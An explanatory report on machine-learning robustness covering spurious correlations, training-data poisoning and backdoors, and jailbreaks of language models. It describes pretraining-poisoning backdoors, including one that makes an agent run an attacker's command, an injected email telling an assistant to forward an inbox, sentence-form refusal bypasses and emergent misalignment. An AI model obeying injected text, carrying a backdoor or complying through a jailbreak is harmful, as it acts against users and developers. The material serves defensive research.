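Relying on a spurious correlation can improve a model's accuracy under adversarial attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five. The stronger the link between tint and class, the more accurate the model was under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. The tint changed one colour channel by about 64 brightness steps, which an attack limited to a few such steps cannot undo.

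### When the same perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the trade-off disappears. They trained one linear classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the training data, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then tested both classifiers on data without the spurious correlation.

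Whether the second classifier did better depended on the type of limit on the perturbation, how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training, and how easy each feature was to read. The researchers measure this ease, or *separability*, by how far apart the two classes lie compared with the spread within each class. Perturbations with an ℓ2 limit gave no consistent benefit. Those with an ℓ∞ limit helped over a broad range of conditions when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, ℓ∞ perturbations helped if the core feature was more separable, but could do harm if the spurious feature was.

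An ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same amount from every feature's signal, so weaker signals lose a larger share. In a simplified calculation, suppose a feature averages +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same spread for every feature. If a spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ζ of cases, its average signal is only (2ζ − 1)μ, because the disagreements cancel some of the agreements. The table shows the effect of subtracting 0.1 from each signal.

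| Core μ | Spurious μ | Agreement ζ | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost | Reliance on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | Falls |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 10% | 5.6% | Rises |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 5% | 11.1% | Falls |

Wang and colleagues report these regimes, which fit the earlier result that ℓ∞ training favours a spurious feature only when it is larger than the core feature. An ℓ2 attack removes more signal from whichever feature has more weight. A feature that is sometimes wrong gets less weight than its average signal would suggest, so it loses a smaller share of that signal than the core feature does.

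The experiments used synthetic data with two features. Wang and colleagues got matching results with standard adversarial training, but only on the same kind of data, and they acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images. A camera maker can count how many of its training photographs have a hedge behind the sign, but it has no comparable way to find out whether hedges are easier for its network to recognize than octagons, so it has to test whether adversarial training will help.

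### Sentence form in language models

Text contains shortcuts too. Sagawa and colleagues also studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" were common in the contradictory training examples, and a model that was 82.5% accurate on average was 65.7% accurate on the group where it did worst.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) looks for a less obvious shortcut, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. If geography questions usually follow the same sequence of adverbs, verbs and nouns, a model may learn to treat that sequence as a sign of geography. In the paper's example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

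To test this, they trained versions of the language model OLMo-2 further on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The largest version completed 94% of facts correctly in the usual pattern. Replacing key words with their opposites lowered accuracy only to 93%. Putting the facts into a pattern from another subject lowered it to 40%, although the new sentences still made sense. The smaller versions had similar results.

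The evidence on commercial models is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the mood of short texts fell from 69% to 36% when reworded instructions followed a pattern on which it had previously failed. Shaib and colleagues could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data in question, so they call this result speculative. They also did not test reasoning models, and GPT-4o is now well behind the leading systems.

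The shortcut also affected safety training. A version of OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. Adding text in a pattern from a set of reasoning exercises whose training data contained no refusals cut this to 2.5% in the most effective variant. Patterns from mathematics exercises raised the refusal rate in eight of ten variants, so unfamiliar form does not always reduce refusals. As with the X-ray mark, this reliance on form could cause errors when an ordinary user happens to phrase a request oddly, and someone could also exploit it deliberately.

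### Tests that a shortcut can pass

Adversarial training could make a sign-reading camera rely more on background cues such as hedges, and the maker might not detect this with the usual tests. Accuracy under pixel attacks could rise, while accuracy in simulated fog and blur fell no more than accuracy on clear images. The maker could report both results truthfully without knowing that the camera had become more dependent on hedges.

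None of those tests could have revealed the model's reliance on the hedge. A pixel attack changes the image too little to remove a hedge, and simulated fog obscures the hedge and the sign together. A random sample of new photographs from the same roads contains the same hedges. The maker would have to break the correlation deliberately, for example by pasting signs onto new backgrounds, as Sagawa and colleagues did with birds.

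A test for shortcuts would also need enough examples of each unusual combination, such as a waterbird on land. A random sample of 1,000 images with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set would include about 12 of these. If a model's true accuracy on them were 60%, it could get anywhere from four to ten right, so the manufacturer would learn very little from the sample. Regulators who want to detect shortcuts therefore have to ask for results by group, with a minimum number of examples in each. If a manufacturer retrains a model to pass an attack test, the group results from before the retraining no longer apply.

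## Poisoned training data that shifts the distribution

A model can learn by accident to recognise stop signs by the hedges behind them. Someone who can alter the training data can teach it a link like that on purpose. Distribution shift usually occurs when the training data are what the maker intended but the roads are different, as when a driverless taxi crosses a border. Poisoning makes the training data wrong while the roads remain as the maker expected, so a check of road conditions would find nothing.

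### How 1% of the data can control a prediction

Let P be the distribution that a developer means to collect, and Q the distribution of whatever else gets into the training data. If Q supplies a share ε of the data, then

> training distribution = (1 − ε)P + εQ

The statistician Peter Huber proposed this contamination model in 1964, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) recounts. Q, the distribution of the contaminated data, can be anything, so the same formula applies whatever the cause. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) gives causes that range from a curator's errors to deliberate poisoning.

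An event's probability under the mixture differs from its probability under P by ε times the difference between its probabilities under Q and P. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the gap is at most ε. Statisticians call the largest such gap across all events the *total variation distance*, and *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) relies on the same bound. An attacker who controls 1% of the data therefore cannot change how often anything appears in it by more than one percentage point.

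A classifier learns how often a label goes with a feature, and an attacker can change that frequency greatly by poisoning a small share of the training data. Suppose 100 of a developer's 10,000 images come from an attacker, and each has a small yellow square on it and the label "speed limit". Five of the other 9,900 images happen to contain a similar square and have other labels. The attacker has changed only 1% of the data set, but 95% of the images with a yellow square (100 of 105) now have the label "speed limit". Without the attacker's images, that share would be zero.

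More generally, if the trigger appears in a share r of the clean data, always with other labels, then

> Pr(attacker's label given the trigger) = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)r)

In the example, r is about 0.05%. If the attacker had chosen something that appears in 10% of clean images, such as a lamp post, the result would have been only 9%. The damage is also harder to detect when the trigger is rare. A random test set of 10,000 clean images would include about five with yellow squares, so a model that misread all five would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

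### Three aims of poisoning

A backdoor like this is only one use of poisoned data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by what they damage. Some lower a model's overall performance. Early attacks on spam filters, for example, used spam full of words from legitimate email, which made the filters block genuine messages. Developers can usually detect this kind of attack with standard accuracy tests.

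Other attacks affect a few chosen inputs or a subgroup, such as the signs in one town. Only a test of that subgroup would show the problem, as with the waterbirds on land. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model behaves normally for every group until the trigger appears.

General damage depends heavily on the poisoned share, ε. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that under smooth conditions a small amount of poison moves a model's parameters in proportion to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, the extra loss is proportional to ε², so 2% poison does about four times as much harm as 1%. Their language models did not follow this rule exactly, because the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but influential examples may be responsible.

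### A backdoor can look like a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet's training images and kept the label "cat", so every poisoned image was at least plausible. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to classify it as a cat.

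An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball, and they cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for deer. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 such natural backdoors. Existing scanners, built to detect planted backdoors, found at most 65.

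The contamination formula helps explain the difficulty, because the same data set can arise with or without an attack. If a data set contains many pictures of cats in hats, people may often photograph cats that way, or an attacker may have added the pictures. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that two different intended distributions, each with its own contamination, can produce the same mixture, so even unlimited data would not reveal which one the developer intended.

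Detection methods get around this by making assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify a way for each to fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network | An attacker who knows the method can make them blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | A hat may not fit the description |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Correctly labelled poison may improve it |
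| Features that appear in more examples than an attacker can alter are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

The researchers assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with it changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first. Their detection method worked against a range of standard attacks. But the method detects influence, which natural features can also have. In a clean data set, the strongest feature might be a rare breed of dog, and the method could then remove pictures the model needs.

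Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, found many possible triggers among the everyday objects in two public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images. They counted how often each pair of objects appeared in the same photograph and identified objects that often appeared with many others, including jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences. The photographs already contained these objects, but planting a backdoor still required changing labels, for example on photographs that showed a guitar together with jeans.

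With a fifth of the training data poisoned in this way, models gave the attacker's label to 68% of test images containing the trigger. Their accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. So much poison and such a noticeable loss of accuracy might well make a careful developer suspicious. Detection methods did badly, however. The best of the four that Wenger and colleagues tried found 65% of the poisoned images, but removing those images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. A search for edited pictures would have found nothing, because every photograph was genuine and only the labels were false.

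### When adversarial training helps

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) used adversarial training to protect models against altered training data instead of altered inputs. Their attacker may change every training image slightly but must keep the correct labels.

Suppose the attacker moves no image further than d. The poisoned distribution then lies within a Wasserstein-infinity distance d of the clean one, and since distance is the same in both directions, the clean distribution lies within d of the poisoned one. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to d guards against every shift of that size, including the shift back to clean data. In symbols,

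> ordinary risk on clean data ≤ adversarial risk on poisoned data

The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after the attacker changed the training images by up to 8 brightness steps per pixel.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| One faint random pattern for each class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

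In the last row, the ordinary model did no better than guessing. It seems to have learned the faint patterns instead of the animals, which were still clearly visible. The same patterns were too fragile to help the adversarially trained model much.

The protection lowers accuracy by nine percentage points when nobody has poisoned the data, and the guarantee fails if the attacker alters images more than the developer allowed for. The guarantee also doesn't cover the yellow squares, because an image with a false label isn't close to the original in the sense the proof requires, however few pixels have changed. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger. A regulator who asked only whether a company had "a defence against poisoning" would not find out which kind of poisoning it covered.

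### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Earlier studies of poisoned language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In the main experiments, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

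The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, each linking a trigger phrase to gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write nonsense after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by *perplexity*, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the writing had noticeably degraded.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, where perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

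The formula for the yellow square suggests that extra clean text does little to weaken the attack because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase. That keeps r close to zero, so the phrase predicts gibberish almost every time, whichever of those two values ε has. The formula doesn't explain why 100 documents were too few. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour.

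The results were similar for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for backdoors planted during *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In one fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and does limited harm. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data.

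### What later studies found

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data, using a simulation instead of posting on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Trying that many pages is an obstacle, but perhaps not a large one for someone with automated accounts.

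Whether poison survives later training seems to depend on what the attacker plants. Graf and colleagues planted mild preferences, such as for one car brand over another. After fine-tuning, their smallest models kept about 40% of the effect and their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with model size for a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text and then put the models through clean training in several stages. Scores on ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. In the most successful version of the attack, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%.

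In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, the figure for the largest model was 1.4%. This run used ten times as many poisoned documents as the 2025 study but produced a much weaker backdoor, for a much more harmful behaviour.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that affects how the model uses software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when those were nearly half of the data. *ToxScreen* (2026), also a fine-tuning study, reports that vulnerability varied with the model and the attack's aim. One 8-billion-parameter model largely resisted a backdoor that causes misclassification, yet was among the most vulnerable to one that stops it refusing requests. A rule that treated 250 documents as the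 threshold for danger, or 0.1% of the data as a safe limit, would therefore have little support.

The most successful trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments was a company's name in a file path, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. An employee could therefore set off the attack with an ordinary request about a file, months or years after the attacker's last involvement. Because nobody chose that input to cause an error, a classification that considers only the input would record the attack as an error on normal data.

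### The same shift without an attacker

Labelling errors are the simplest accidental counterpart to poisoning. If 100 of the 10,000 labels are wrong at random, no feature of the images predicts the errors. But suppose surveyors mark some signs with yellow squares, and a worker misreads the instructions and labels all 100 pictures of those signs "speed limit". The data set could then be identical to the attacker's. Anyone who later discovers the link between the squares and the label can use it as a backdoor, even though nobody planted it.

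A *feedback loop* arises when a model's output influences the data it trains on next. For example, the pneumonia model flags every X-ray with hospital A's mark, so among 100 patients from each hospital it finds 40 of the 42 cases. If doctors order further tests only for the patients it flags, they will confirm those 40 cases and record the other two patients with pneumonia as healthy. Only 1% of the 200 labels are wrong, but every known case in the next training set has hospital A's mark. The model's apparent detection rate therefore rises from 95% to 100%, although it still misses two cases in every 200 patients.

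Training on model output can lose information even if no label is wrong. Suppose an expression appears in one of every 100,000 documents, and a language model reproduces it at exactly that rate. If the model writes 100,000 documents, the chance that none contains the expression is 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those documents cannot learn the expression, and neither can any later model trained on the new model's output. Rare words, dialects and unusual facts would tend to disappear first. Adding fresh human writing prevents a permanent loss, because the (1 − ε)P part of the mixture keeps reintroducing the expression.

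Model output can pass on deliberate poison too. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept the meaning of about two-thirds of planted false claims. A developer who trains on the rewritten text may not know that an attacker was involved.

### Systems that keep learning in use

An outsider can more easily steer the data if a system keeps learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent readings because equipment changes with age. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, and a real attack may then go unnoticed.

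Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the pressure differs by more than 5 units from the previous month's average. An attacker who raises the reported pressure by 4 units a month never sets off the alarm, because the detector checks each monthly change but not the total. After a year the readings are 48 units too high. A worn sensor could drift in the same way. Comparing the readings with a fixed record from the first month would reveal the drift in both cases, but it would also raise alarms about harmless ageing.

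The attacker may not need access to the developer's computers. Vassilev and colleagues note that anyone can submit files to the services that collect malicious software for training detectors, though someone else labels them. If the taxi company retrains its model on pictures from its own cars, the fraudster can add to the training data by putting stickers on signs along the route, and the same stickers could also fool the current model.

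### Telling sabotage from accident

An investigator who finds the 100 images with yellow squares can retrain the model without them to see whether they caused the error, though this may be too expensive for a large language model. Retraining also cannot show whether the images came from an attack or from the worker's mistake, because both would have the same effect on the model.

Evidence about intent has to come from records of how the images and labels entered the training set. *Provenance* records show when and where each file originated. If all 100 files came from one new account that contributed nothing else, sabotage becomes more likely, whereas files from a single survey team's camera would suggest an innocent explanation. Labelling logs show who assigned each label. A worker who misread the instructions would probably have mislabelled red and blue squares too, while an attacker needs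 to mislabel only the yellow ones. Access records might show that someone with no reason to edit labels had changed them. If the system keeps learning, the developer would also need to log every update and keep earlier versions, or the investigator could not tell when the behaviour began.

A careful attacker can imitate an accident by using several accounts or adding a few unrelated mistakes. Some records also cover only part of the process. A digital fingerprint made when the developer collects a file can prove that someone changed the file later, but it can't show whether the file was already poisoned. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added comments as a higher risk, though most new comments are presumably harmless. The developer's logs would show only that its software had downloaded the page. To find out who wrote a comment,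 an investigator would need the website's records, which the site may have deleted long before anyone noticed a problem with the model.

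## Jailbreaks of language models

Unlike a backdoor, a jailbreak doesn't require anyone to tamper with the training data. The user types a request that the model's safety training should have made it refuse, and the model complies. The weakness may still come from the training data, because developers can't include every kind of request in it.

### How models learn to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a common method, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Further training makes the language model more likely to give the kind of answers people prefer. If people consistently prefer refusals over instructions for vandalism, the model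 becomes more likely to refuse such requests, though it may still be able to produce the instructions.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is *competing objectives*. The model has learned to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and some requests make these goals conflict. For example, once an answer has begun helpfully, pretraining strongly favours continuing it over refusing partway through.

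The other reason is *mismatched generalisation*. Safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples than pretraining, so a model may understand a rare dialect or text format in which it has never learned to refuse. This is a distribution shift, and the shift is the same whether the sender is a schoolchild who writes in the dialect or a criminal who chose it because the safety training missed it. The speech recogniser's Austrian users also fell outside the expected range, but the recogniser might misunderstand them, whereas the language model understands the dialect but fails to refuse harmful requests written in it.

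A model that can't understand a request is unlikely to give a useful harmful answer. The danger comes from requests that the model understands but its safety training doesn't cover, and there can be more of these as models learn to handle more kinds of input. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

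Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks, which succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tested against leading models of 2023. This is good evidence that both weaknesses existed, but weaker evidence that they explain every jailbreak. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood.

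### Why the older vocabulary fits badly

The usual definition of adversarial risk assumes small changes that leave the right answer the same. With text, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the right answer stays the same. Translating a request changes every word but keeps its meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it. Wei and colleagues note that jailbreaks, unlike most adversarial examples, tend to make sense to a human reader and can work on many different requests.

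A jailbroken model may interpret a request correctly and answer it accurately when it should have refused. In that case it has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense, as a camera system does when it classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Often there is no single right way to classify a request. In June 2026 Anthropic described how the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. High-risk dual use includes work that professional security testers do every day, such as breaking into a client's network. Whether that work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of the request may show neither.

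Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for help breaking into a network, and 990 of them are testers with permission. Answering everyone helps ten criminals, while refusing everyone turns away 990 professionals. Training on the text can't teach a model to tell the two groups apart, because their requests are identical. Anthropic chose to block such requests until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin.

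The attacker may also be an ordinary customer. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as Nolte and colleagues quote it, concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties". Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has an account and is authorised to enter prompts, though not for that purpose.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection, in its broad sense, includes instructions that users type themselves. Vassilev and colleagues treat these direct attacks separately from *indirect* prompt injection, in which the instructions are in material that the model processes. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, it acts against the user's interests.

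| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the misleading text? | The user | A third party |
| Whose wishes does the model go against? | The developer's | The user's, and usually the developer's |
| Is the action itself forbidden? | Usually | Often not, as with forwarding an email |
| What should the model do? | Refuse, though some cases are disputed | Carry on with the user's task |

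The older vocabulary fits the email much better because the inbox without the planted message is an obvious starting point, and testers can check whether adding the message changes what the assistant does. The remedies also differ, since a developer can train an assistant to distrust commands in emails, but not to distrust everything its user says.

### The same weaknesses without an attacker

Some of the conditions that help a jailbreak also arise when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards.

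| Condition | Deliberate case | Undirected case |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual language or phrasing | A user chooses it to avoid a refusal | A user normally writes that way |
| Repeated attempts | A user resends a request until the model answers | Many people happen to ask the same thing |
| Long conversation | A user gradually steers the model | A person in distress talks to it for hours |
| Fine-tuning | A customer picks data to weaken refusals | A company trains the model for its own product |

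**Repeated attempts.** Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small older model, without disguising or rewording them. They used the default temperature of Ollama, a common program for running models. With one answer per request, none of three automatic judges found a harmful answer.

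They then collected 100 answers to each request. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests. The figure was 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text. One author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%, so random variation seems to have produced real failures.

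A small chance of failure could account for both results. If each answer had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, a test with one answer to each of 50 requests would find no harmful answers 70% of the time. With 100 answers per request, about half the requests would produce at least one harmful answer. Real requests differ in difficulty, but the example shows that a single refusal is weak evidence about a service with millions of users.

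**Unusual languages.** Nguyen and colleagues also translated the requests into four languages with relatively little training text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tested them on three small models. The success rate was 96.0% under the judge based on refusal phrases, but 2.7% under the judge based on how specific and convincing the answers were. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

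A missing refusal isn't always a safety failure, because a small model may only translate a harmful request written in Zulu instead of answering it. But this doesn't show that rare languages are safe, since a larger model that understands Zulu well might give an answer that helps someone do harm. Unusual form had a clearer effect on OLMo-2, which refused far fewer harmful requests when Shaib and colleagues added text in certain sentence patterns.

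**Long conversations.** In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. This can happen even if the user isn't trying to get around the safeguards.

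OpenAI later gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the company's results from May 2026 showed that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so a regulator would also need the starting rate. OpenAI says recognising risks that emerge over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be spread across otherwise ordinary messages.

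**Harmless fine-tuning.** In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affects a model's safety when the customer has no bad intentions. They trained two models on widely used datasets, with one pass through the data for each model. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst score.

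| Model | New training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on Alpaca raised the number of worst-scoring answers from about 18 to about 105. Qi and colleagues suggest the model may lose what it learned in safety training, or that training it to be helpful works against its training to be harmless. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data reduced the rate of such answers to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better. Both models are old, and current ones may be more robust, but a company shouldn't assume that the original safety tests still apply to a model it has adapted.

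The researchers also point out that an attacker could search for the harmless data sets that most weaken refusals. As with the yellow squares, the same training data could come from a careless company or a saboteur, and a filter for harmful examples would flag nothing.

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty restored the honesty score but left more than 20% of answers misaligned.

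The damage from narrow training is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before this training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might one day use this to decide which questions to retest. *Selective Generalization*, a forum post, reports milder effects from data that seemed innocuous. "Jailbreak" is a poor name for these effects because a user can get a harmful answer to an innocent question.

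### What a success rate measures

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to comply with. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such rates often measure different things.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

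> chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. For the higher score, a request counted as a success if any of 392 answers passed, while the lower score used a single answer. An attack that works on only 1% of answers has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on one model, one method led another by 32 percentage points but trailed it by 50 after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

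Two models with the same average compliance rate can pose very different risks, as with the two camera models tested at ten angles. If a model always complies with the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest, its score stays at 20% however many times each request is tried. If it complies with every request 20% of the time, its score rises from 20% with one attempt per request to almost 100% with 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in experiments with Llama 2. Over most of the range, raising the temperature hardly changed the compliance rate for single attempts, but it gave more requests a small chance of succeeding, and the share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose.

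The judge can change the result as much as the attack does. Let α be the true success rate. If a judge correctly recognises a share T of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share F of failed ones as successes, the expected result is

> reported rate = Tα + F(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge correctly flags 76% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers.

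Jailbreak success rates also depend on what counts as harm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The original study had reported success rates of over 80% in that category and presented them as a failure of the safeguards.

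A success rate also counts all harmful answers equally. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published with its account of the Fable 5 safeguards, scores jailbreaks on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but one that produces the same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

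Other bodies are working on similar scales. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed one in November, modelled on the scores security teams use for software flaws.

### How well current models resist

Resistance to jailbreaks varies widely between developers. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Cost is a more useful measure than a percentage alone because it reflects the effort an attack takes, which the formula for adversarial risk leaves out.

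Skilled testers can still get past some models' defences. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the American think tank CNAS, distinguishes *universal* jailbreaks, which work across many requests, from narrow ones, which work on one or a few. In January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak of its defences after 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also took only hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer tasks.

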